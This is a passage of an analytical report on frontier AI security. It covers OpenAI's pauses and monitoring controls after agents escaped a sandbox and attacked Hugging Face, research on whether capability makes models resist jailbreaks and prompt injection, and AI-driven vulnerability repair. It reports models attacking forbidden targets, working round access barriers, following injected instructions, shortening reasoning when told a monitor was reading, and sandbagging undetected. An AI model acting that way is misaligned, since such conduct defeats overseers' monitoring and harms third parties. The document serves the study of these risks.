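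OpenAI resumed its large run on August 28 and had to stop again within a month, which is the strongest evidence that the first pause was too short. But a longer pause might not have exposed the gap, since the company found it only when an agent used it. Some weaknesses appear only during real work, so a developer may learn more from several short pauses than from one long one, provided that each failure is small and somebody notices it quickly.

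OpenAI paused even though it and its main rivals had weakened their earlier promises to pause alone. It also tried to get others to share the burden. Sam Altman told staff in September that he was considering a coordinated pause with competitors, though Siddiqui thought it might be difficult to agree on one. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asked governments to require all frontier developers to secure the systems they control, so that rivals that had avoided the expense would have to bear it too. This would help OpenAI commercially, but it also addresses the reason a single company underinvests in security.

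### The November controls

By November, OpenAI had turned many of its emergency measures into routine ones. Training now takes place offline, and a job stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). When someone orders a research job to stop, the model's output ends within 35 seconds. On November 9, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, according to its *Safety* page.

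These controls are much faster than the August ones. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting a problem, and staff then had another 30 minutes to decide whether it was a false alarm. A fast-moving group of agents could have worked for an hour before anyone stopped it. An automatic halt also avoids relying on the kind of judgement that failed on June 27, but it stops some harmless jobs.

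In July, the alarm that exposed the attack on Hugging Face came six days after the attack ended, so responding to the alarm faster would have made little difference. The new controls therefore depend on monitors detecting an escape. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its motives, which is one limit on monitoring. In October, METR reported that outside reviewers had found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

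## Do more capable models become more secure?

Developers would depend less on monitors and sandboxes if models were harder to trick and less likely to exceed their access. Some researchers expect greater capability to help with both. A weak model may follow an instruction hidden in a web page because it can't distinguish a command from the text around it. A more capable model can infer that a user who asked for hotel prices didn't want to send private emails to a stranger. It may also infer that an order to leave a database alone rules out reaching the same data by another route.

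A model needs more than understanding to respond safely under attack. In the OpenAI study *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) list four conditions: the model has to separate instructions from the other material it reads, somebody has to write rules, the model has to know them, and it has to apply them to situations unlike its training, which attackers look for. General ability should help a model separate instructions from other text and apply rules in new situations, but it can't supply rules that nobody wrote or taught.

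If capability does bring security, four things should follow:

- Larger models should be harder to attack than smaller ones with the same security training.
- A single model should resist attacks better when it has longer to reason.
- The most capable models on the market should also rank near the top for security.
- Each new release should resist attacks and respect limits better than the one before.

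### Larger models

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety gains. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen ordinary benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score.

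Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their scores on each safety benchmark, and compared each safety ranking with the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings match, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other.

| Test of resistance to attack | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Logic questions that had fooled older models | 81.5% |
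| Language questions altered with typos and distracting sentences | 65.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Jailbreaks written by an attacking model | −42.8% |
| Nonsense text optimised by computer to break refusals | −28.4% |

More capable models did better on the older security tests, but those tests largely measured the same abilities as ordinary exams. Scores on altered language questions had a 65.5% correlation with capability, compared with 61.7% for the same questions without the alterations. More capable models tended to do slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks. This may be partly because a model that can't give useful instructions for a crime will appear to resist every attempt to extract them. The models tested are also old. Llama 3 70B was among the most capable of them, and current models are far more capable.

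Existing models differ in training as well as size, so ranking them can't show the effect of size alone. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) came closer to isolating that effect by comparing models that had the same training but ranged from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters. Most of these models classified text, for example as spam or genuine email. The attacks added a short string to the text to turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Howe and colleagues counted only answers that had been right before the attack, so a small model's ordinary mistakes didn't make it look insecure.

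Without security training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. When models sorted film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest one almost every time and one with 12 billion parameters less than 20% of the time. But in spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and when models compared the lengths of words, size made no difference.

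Howe and colleagues then gave the models adversarial training, in which they repeatedly attacked each model and retrained it with the attacked examples added to its training data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the success rate of attacks from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of protection. They also resisted attacks better when the attacker moved the string from the end of the text to a point near the end, although no model resisted reliably when the string came first. This is good evidence that capability and security are complements, since each round of training protected larger models more, though each round also used more computing in a larger model.

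Attackers still had the advantage at every model size. When both sides doubled their computing, attacks succeeded more often. If an attacker needed only 40% more computing to keep up each time the defender doubled its own, then after ten doublings the defender would be using 1,024 times as much computing as at the start, and the attacker about 29 times as much. The attackers' advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues think it could eventually reverse. It is unknown whether this has happened in frontier models, which are much larger than any they tested.

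Studies of image recognition are more optimistic about some kinds of attack. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) finds that attack success falls by about 13 percentage points with each tenfold increase in a model's parameters, largely regardless of how developers trained it. That average covers random noise, masks and fixed sets of altered images, none of which adapts to the model under attack. Ren and colleagues found that models' scores on a fixed set of difficult images had a 97.9% correlation with general ability, while their scores against attacks computed for each model had a correlation of −41.8%.

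### The gap between attacker and target

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, varied the attacker as well as the target. They removed the safety training from 22 models and had them write jailbreaks for 29 targets, with up to 25 attempts at each harmful request. Targets with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, were generally harder to break. Attack success fell sharply once the target's score passed the attacker's. Panfilov and colleagues cite *Safetywashing* in support, but its jailbreak results contradict theirs. Its scores, which measure the share of attacks that failed, were generally lower for more capable models.

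Panfilov and colleagues also derived a forecast. It converts each score p into ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, and subtracts the target's value from the attacker's to get a gap δ. If q is the share of harmful requests on which the attacker succeeds, then

ln(q/(1 − q)) = 1.73δ − 0.79

The paper assumes that a human attacker would score 89.8%. By this formula, the attacker would succeed on 64% of requests against a model that scores 80%, 31% against a model with the same score as the attacker, and 11% against a model that scores 95%.

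The forecast uses the target's general ability as a proxy for its defences, but the two don't always match. Four early Llama models, from Meta, were much more resistant to attacks than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that Meta had trained some of them to refuse too readily and another to withstand attacks. Later Llama models returned to the general trend, so a developer can give up some security while releasing more capable models.

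### Time to reason

Changing how long a model reasons tests the argument more cleanly, because the model, its training and the attack stay the same. Zaremba and colleagues did this with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, without giving either model special training against the attacks.

In one experiment, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker filled the passage with worked examples that all gave the answer 42, hoping the model would copy them. More examples made the attack stronger, but for any number of examples, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Instructions planted in a web page also stopped working in most settings.

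Forty human red-teamers attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was doing. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest reasoning setting and 22.6 at the highest. When Zaremba and colleagues reused successful attacks from other settings, 36% worked at the lowest setting and 19% at the highest. More reasoning, which also improves ordinary answers, made the model harder to attack, but the extra attempts may take an attacker only an afternoon.

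Extra reasoning helped little against more realistic misuse. An attacking model would remove the harmful purpose from a request and ask for similar facts as general information. Answering might then break no clear rule, and more reasoning can't settle a case that the rules leave open. Attackers can also try to make the target model think less, although a developer can watch for suspiciously short reasoning.

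Later work found the same benefit in open models, with conditions. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) reports that longer reasoning makes a model less secure if the attacker can read the reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that extra reasoning adds the most protection to models that are already robust, for example through adversarial training. Developers that skip security training should therefore expect a model's intelligence to protect it less.

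Commercial models show a similar effect. In tests by Cisco, attacks over several messages succeeded against Grok 4.1 Fast 88.30% of the time with reasoning off and 43.47% with it on. Cisco describes its results as comparative rather than causal, and xAI may have trained the two modes differently. Even with reasoning on, Grok did worse than 12 of the other 13 models.

### Rankings across developers

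Cisco tested 15 model configurations, sending each about 2,000 single harmful prompts and about 470 attacks in which the attacker could respond to refusals. The company's interest in selling AI security products wouldn't obviously lead it to favour small models over large ones.

| Model | Success with a single prompt | Success over several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
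| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

On single prompts, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 looked almost equally secure, and both looked much more secure than Amazon's lightweight Nova 2 Lite. Over several messages, however, Nova 2 Lite was the hardest of all 15 models to break. The clearest evidence against the argument that more capable models are more secure is that attackers succeeded against GPT-5.4 about twice as often as against the smaller, less capable models in its family, GPT-5.4 Mini (12.18%) and GPT-5.4 Nano (12.61%), though OpenAI may have trained the three differently.

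F5 Labs (2026), whose parent company sells AI security products, publishes a monthly security index alongside an average of capability scores. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 ranked first on both. Grok 4.5 was also highly capable, scoring 53.8% to Fable's 59.9%, but it had the lowest security score, 45.20 to Fable's 98.01. FAR.AI had also found Grok easy to break. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 ranked fourth of 31 for capability and 24th for security.

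A model's security seems to depend more on who built it than on how capable it is. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, scored 97.40 for security, within a point of Fable. A month earlier, F5 Labs' *Adversarial Tales* (2026) observed that high security scores had usually come from smaller or more conservative models, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an exception. The index is more useful for comparing models within a month than over time. Grok 4.3 scored 16.25 in July and 70.28 in August, which is hard to explain by any change in the model.

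### Astra and its predecessor

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides the best support for the idea that newer models are more secure. It compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, and lower figures are better.

| Unwanted result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a forbidden target during a hacking test | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
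| Worked round a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Fell to at least one of 15 prompt injections | 27.0% | 8.5% |

The hacking test was a response to the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym and planted an easier target in nearby systems that the model had no permission to attack. Sol went after it in more than half of the runs (56% in OpenAI's announcement two days earlier). Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately 1.3% of the time. In OpenAI's own prompt-injection test, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%, which cuts the failure rate to about an eighteenth of what it was.

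Astra was less reliable when its instructions didn't state the limit. The UK AI Security Institute gave it difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge, for example by inventing identities to slip malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. The institute couldn't tell how much a suspicion that the setting was fake influenced Astra's behavior.

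OpenAI's previous upgrade had the opposite effect on how well the model kept to its task. GPT-5.6 was better at hacking than GPT-5.5, but OpenAI found it more likely to take actions the user hadn't asked for, though these were still rare.

Astra's better behaviour is also harder to verify, because its written reasoning reveals less about misconduct than Sol's did. Astra can do many more tasks without writing reasoning, and it sometimes shortened its reasoning when testers told it a monitor was reading. When they instructed it to underperform, it could do so undetected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning in unrelated text, and the company is still investigating why the model has gained so much control over what it writes.

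This complicates one of OpenAI's most realistic comparisons. The company replayed 54,218 of its own coding tasks with both models, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, so part of the drop could come from Astra not writing about its misbehaviour. Astra's reasoning also mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Suspicion of a test probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags in the tasks where neither model mentioned a test. Apollo Research, which had three days with Astra, saw similar suspicion and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests weren't substantial evidence either way. The hacking test is more convincing, because an attack on a planted target is visible whatever the model writes.

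### Capability or training?

OpenAI worked on Astra's security as well as its capability. It used an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to train the model against prompt injections, and it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions during reinforcement learning. It also changed the pre-training data and concentrated on teaching the model to respect restrictions. Any of these changes could have produced the better results, even if Astra had been no more capable.

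A correlation between capability and security may be due to a confounder, a third factor that affects both. If wealthy developers train more capable models and also hire more security staff, capability and security will rise together across the industry even if neither affects the other. Astra's extra security training and extra capability came in the same release, so comparing it with Sol measures their combined effect.

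Separating the effect of capability from the effect of security training would require two more models, one as capable as Astra with Sol's security training and one as capable as Sol with Astra's. OpenAI hasn't described either. The table below gives made-up rates of successful attack for all four combinations.

| | Light security training | Heavy security training |
|---|---|---|
| Less capable model | 50% | 30% |
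| More capable model | 45% | 10% |

Capability alone lowered the rate by just 5 points, while heavy training lowered it by 20 points in the weaker model and 35 in the stronger one. Capability and training are therefore complements, but most of the protection would disappear if the developer cut the training. A developer that published only the 50% and the 10% would appear to have shown that capability brings security. Depending on the two unpublished figures, capability could account for nearly all of that drop or none of it.

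To get the real numbers, a developer would take models at several levels of capability, give each the same security training, and have equally strong adversaries attack them all. It is hard to decide what counts as the same training. Larger models in the study by Howe and colleagues needed fewer training examples but more computing, so they would look better if every model got the same number of examples and worse if every model got the same amount of computing. A careful experiment would report both comparisons.

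The adversaries would also have to adapt to each model. OpenAI built one of its jailbreak collections by having attackers break its earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly on it. The company reduced a related problem by taking half of the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used to train Astra. Having the adversaries attack every model from scratch would be fairer still. A company that already sells a model in several sizes could run most of this experiment itself, and the results would help it decide how much security training its next model needs.

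### Attackers get better models too

Evidence from models other than Astra also suggests that capability helps defenders. OpenAI's older models were harder to attack when they reasoned for longer, even without new security training, and larger models learned more from each adversarial example. Human attackers improve more slowly than the models they attack. If these were the only factors, a developer could expect its security work to achieve more with each generation.

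But attackers can use models as well. Panfilov and colleagues found that a model's success as an attacker rose almost linearly with its general ability. They also found that about 1,500 harmful examples were enough to remove the safety training from an open-weight model. F5 Labs cites an Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in 2026. The newest closed model may therefore be more capable than the attackers' models for only a short time. Older models still in service become easier to break as attackers' models improve. By Panfilov and colleagues' formula, a model that scores 80% on general ability would comply with 31% of harmful requests from an attacker of equal ability, and with 65% from an attacker that scores 90%.

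More capable models weren't reliably harder to break in the 2025 contest to attack AI agents, and some attacks work because the target is capable. F5 Labs describes one in which the attacker gives the model a distorted moral rule and tells it to judge an action by that rule alone. The attack worked 44.8% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, but 86.7% on GPT-5 and 91.1% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers who devised it think stronger models are better at following instructions and so more likely to reason within whatever framework they are given. Businesses want this ability because they need models to apply their own policies on refunds or moderation.

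## Can capable models do the work of defence?

A model that can break into other people's software can also search its owner's software for the same weaknesses. This is a second reason to expect capability and security to advance together, and it would hold even if models never became harder to trick. Skilled security workers are scarce, so if models can do part of their work, each gain in capability also gives defenders more labour.

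Models already do several security jobs. OpenAI trained Astra against attacks written by an automated attacker, Anthropic had AI investigators audit Opus 4.6, and OpenAI uses automated investigators to watch its own agents. OpenAI's *The Defense Factory* describes the next step, in which agents continuously find, check and repair flaws while staff automate more and more of the process. OpenAI expects defenders who need a person at every step to be too slow against attackers whose agents run continuously.

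Developers make a related argument for building frontier models. Some dangers appear only in the most capable models, so researchers with only weaker ones can't study them. Anthropic has argued this since 2023. The break-in at Hugging Face gives the argument some support, since much weaker agents probably couldn't have organised themselves through a message board. But the argument shows that researchers need access to a frontier model, not that they need to build one. METR and Transluce study models that other organisations trained. The argument is also stronger for building one frontier model and examining it slowly than for releasing a new one every few months.

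### From a contest to real software

The best public evidence on how well models do security work concerns flaws in ordinary software. In August 2025 DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven teams' automated systems searched large programs without human help. The systems found 54 of the 70 flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted, and wrote repairs for 11. A repair counted in the contest once it passed the tests, but in practice the software's maintainers, who may be volunteers, must also accept it, and users such as hospitals must install it.

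On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. According to Anthropic (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave about 50 organisations access so they could repair their software before attackers obtained a similar model. The first partners included Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation.

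Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by late May. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious.

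Partners mostly repair their own products quietly, so outsiders can follow only the open-source part of the work. Anyone can read and reuse open-source code, and the maintainers who look after it are often volunteers. The table gives the counts that Anthropic (2026) published on November 2.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws reported by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
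| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to be repaired | 629 |

About 12% of the reported flaws have a known repair. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers, without the outside review.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 repairs, far fewer than the figure of 629, and calls the result a "staggering failure". According to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), the counts differ because Anthropic's public ledger marks 217 entries as fixed, while the figure of 629 also includes repairs that maintainers released without replying to the report. He also points out that the 94.2% share of confirmed flaws applies only to the 17% of findings that somebody reviewed. That share includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix.

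VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and has an interest in the argument, but some of its evidence is harder to dismiss. It found 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and attackers had exploited only two of them. The count alone doesn't show whether most of the flaws were unimportant or defenders fixed them before attackers could exploit them.

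### How big a jump was Mythos?

The forum post *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that Anthropic had little reason to restrict Mythos if older models could find the same flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence and distinguished discovery, which means finding a flaw, from exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack.

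Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of these benchmarks measure exploit development, so the jump in that skill is well established.

The evidence on discovering flaws is weaker. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that notable organisations published around 1,500 serious flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and OpenAI was paying for similar work. More searching would turn up more flaws even if the model were no better at finding them. In curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, Mythos found one minor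 flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos outperformed the AI tools he had used before.

The clearest gain was therefore in building working attacks, the skill attackers need to break in. This skill also helps defenders, because a working attack proves that a flaw is real and saves people from having to check. Epoch thinks this saved work may be Mythos's main practical advantage for defence.

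### When finding outruns repair

Checking and repairing software flaws now limit progress more than finding them does. Suppose the volunteers who maintain a group of open-source projects used to learn of 100 flaws a month and repair them all. A new model raises the number found to 500 a month, but the volunteers still have time to repair only 100, so the backlog grows by 400 a month.

| Time since the model arrived | Found | Repaired | Backlog |
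|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| 6 months | 3,000 | 600 | 2,400 |
| 12 months | 6,000 | 1,200 | 4,800 |

If a better model found 1,000 flaws a month but repairs stayed at 100, the backlog would grow by 900 a month and nobody would be better protected. Doubling repairs to 200 a month would double the protection, although the backlog would still grow by 300 a month if findings stayed at 500. If repairs instead started at 100 and grew by 20% every month, they would overtake those 500 new findings in the tenth month and clear the backlog in the sixteenth.

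The flaws were there before the model found them, so the backlog of unrepaired flaws doesn't make the software worse. Users are about as safe as they were, as long as attackers can't find the same flaws and nobody leaks the list. Once attackers have an equally good model, they can find the unrepaired flaws too.

Which flaws the volunteers repair also matters. If only 50 of each month's 500 flaws are serious, volunteers who make 100 repairs a month can fix all the serious ones by starting with them. That requires reliable severity ratings, and Claude's have been too high. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

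Real maintainers are similarly short of time. Some asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they needed longer to design repairs. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, reports that the group that catalogues flaws for the OpenJS Foundation, which supports many widely used JavaScript projects, stopped all security work for nearly three weeks in the autumn. Unpaid volunteers do most of this work, and no emergency arose during the break. The group published a record 34 flaws in September, even though it closed on the 17th.

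Anthropic has run short of reviewers too. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws by October. Anthropic responded by letting projects opt in to reports that no person has checked. This speeds up reporting but moves the checking to the maintainers. VulnCheck reports that curl rejected 19 of 34 such reports, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* advises that the service suits projects that already keep up with their serious reports, which excludes many of the projects that most need help.

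Models can write repairs in addition to reports, and OpenAI's results suggest that this helps. OpenAI's *Daybreak* covers 65 open-source projects, in which models and expert reviewers identified 1,885 issues and produced 661 tested repairs. Maintainers accepted 458 repairs, equal to 69% of those produced and 24% of the number of issues identified. The comparison with Anthropic's 12% is loose, because OpenAI worked with far fewer projects and counts a repair when a maintainer accepts it, while Anthropic counts it only once it is released. Still, a tested repair leaves a maintainer with less to do than a description of the problem alone.

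Google's CodeMender agent also contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in the six months to October 2025. Cornelißen runs a small service that checks every finding before reporting it. It reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers fixed 80% of them, which suggests that fewer, better reports can lead to more fixes per report.

Companies can repair their own code more easily because they don't have to find a volunteer, explain the problem and wait. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product used Claude Opus 4.7 to repair over 2,100 flaws in their own software, more than three times the number of known open-source repairs in the November count. The open-source figures therefore probably understate what models do for defence as a whole, though the companies' repairs are harder for outsiders to verify.

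### Which side gains more

Attackers and defenders often rely on the same knowledge, as OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025. A better model therefore helps both, and which side gains more depends on what each can do with it.

OpenAI says defenders start with two advantages. They can give an agent direct access to their own source code, while an outsider may see only the finished product, and they can use frontier models before comparable ones are freely available. The first advantage disappears for open-source software, because attackers can read the code too. OpenAI estimates elsewhere that open-source software makes up 70–90% of modern code, so for much of what companies run, defenders have only the advantage of earlier access to better models.

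A repair protects users only after they install it, and publishing it can help attackers find the flaw. By convention, researchers wait 90 days before revealing a flaw, or until about 45 days after a repair appears, if that comes sooner. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can now turn public clues into working attacks, so projects need to release repairs faster. The fully automated intrusion that Google described in November started from such clues. A repair may also never reach a released version. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses flaws that developers have fixed in a project's main code but not in the version people download, where anyone can find them by comparing the two.

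Old systems give attackers a further advantage. A hospital may depend on a scanner whose manufacturer stopped issuing updates years ago, so if a model finds a flaw in it, the hospital will have no patch to install. The hospital can still isolate the machine, require a second proof of identity at login and keep detailed logs. Anthropic recommends such measures because they don't depend on any single patch arriving in time.

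The length of the defenders' lead is uncertain. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to match Mythos within 6 to 12 months. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, cites an estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by seven months. F5 Labs quotes an estimate of four months, on average, for open-weight models. Nearly seven months passed between Glasswing's launch and Anthropic's count of 629 open-source repairs. If the lead was seven months, defenders had used most of it by then, and 88% of the reported flaws still had no known repair.

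A seven-month lead is useful. The UK AI Security Institute measures hacking ability by how long a task would take a human expert. Before Mythos, it found that the length of task models could manage doubled roughly every four to five months. At that rate, a model seven months ahead can handle tasks about three times as long.

Defenders can also renew their lead as new models arrive. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a model trained to find and repair flaws, on November 5. If defenders get each new model first, they may stay a few months ahead even as older abilities spread. Repairs also last, so attackers who later match Mythos's abilities won't find the flaws it helped fix. The curl result suggests that intensive searching can leave little for the next model to find, although Firefox, which developers had also tested heavily, still had 271 flaws. New code brings new flaws, so the advantage will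 last longer where developers check code before they release it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that many partners now do this.

### Who gets access first

Staged access gives trusted defenders a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets. OpenAI's programme had two levels in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Daybreak Blue offered GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level restrictions on hacking. Daybreak Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, which could check whether an attack worked and do more advanced research. Users accept stricter identity checks and closer monitoring in return for greater freedom.

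Keeping the group small reduces the risk of a leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing control of its access in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is about 5% with 50 organisations, 18% with 200, and nearly 100% with 10,000. Because the model stays on the developer's machines, staff can limit the damage by spotting a stolen account and closing it.

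Limiting access to a small group also leaves out most defenders. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June and estimated that hundreds of thousands would eventually need the most advanced tools. Even at 200,000, the first 200 would be 0.1% of the total. Anthropic chose organisations whose failure would do the most damage, and for most of the new ones it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool. A repair to a widely used product protects all its users, but it doesn't help a small water utility whose main weakness is how it configured its own network.

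OpenAI made this criticism in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), published within three weeks of Glasswing's start. It argued that confining such models to a few approved partners "misses the central challenge", because attackers will use whatever they can get, and it favoured wider access with stricter conditions at each level. By September, OpenAI was limiting Astra's most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. OpenAI may not have changed its general view of access, but having a more dangerous model led it towards the policy it had criticised.

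Many small organisations couldn't run a frontier cyber model safely if they had one. OpenAI therefore supplies its models to security firms and consultancies, including CrowdStrike, Cisco and Accenture, which use them on their clients' behalf. The clients never get direct access, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). This extends protection to organisations without their own specialists, but only if they can afford a security firm. OpenAI has also promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for local governments, community banks, nonprofits and others. That figure is based on what OpenAI would normally charge, not on what the computing costs or how much access defenders will use.

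All these arrangements leave defenders dependent on a developer's choices. Amazon and Google are both founding Glasswing partners and investors in Anthropic, so a competitor that has to wait for access may see even a fair choice of partners as self-interested. Defenders can also lose access for reasons unrelated to them. When the US government restricted Fable and Mythos in June, even trusted organisations lost Mythos. A defender that relies on one developer's model needs a second way to do the same work.

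### Does this protect the model itself?

A developer could help repair a lot of other people's software while leaving its own model easy to steal or jailbreak. Fixing a flaw in Firefox doesn't stop an employee from copying weights or a user from disguising a harmful request, so spending on Glasswing or Daybreak is a poor measure of how well Anthropic or OpenAI protects its own models.

However, developers can use the same tools on their own systems. In a recent internal effort, more than 250 people at OpenAI used its latest security models to find and repair flaws across the company, treating the work as urgently as a live incident. OpenAI cautions that marking a flaw as closed doesn't mean anyone has independently verified the repair. OpenAI says it planned another round in November with researchers from the security firm Cathedral. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped through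 a previously unknown software flaw, which is what such a search is meant to find. But a search of the code wouldn't have corrected the misjudged alarm of June 27, and it takes staff and chips away from other work.

Repairing flaws in outside software still helps where a developer's own safeguards can't. Once a flaw is repaired, it can't be exploited by an attacker using stolen weights or a rival's unfiltered model, or by a model that escapes from a test. This benefit is largely confined to hacking. Someone can use a model to help make a biological weapon without exploiting a software flaw, so more capable models would have to help defenders in other ways, such as detecting outbreaks or developing vaccines. Those take much longer to reach people than a software update.
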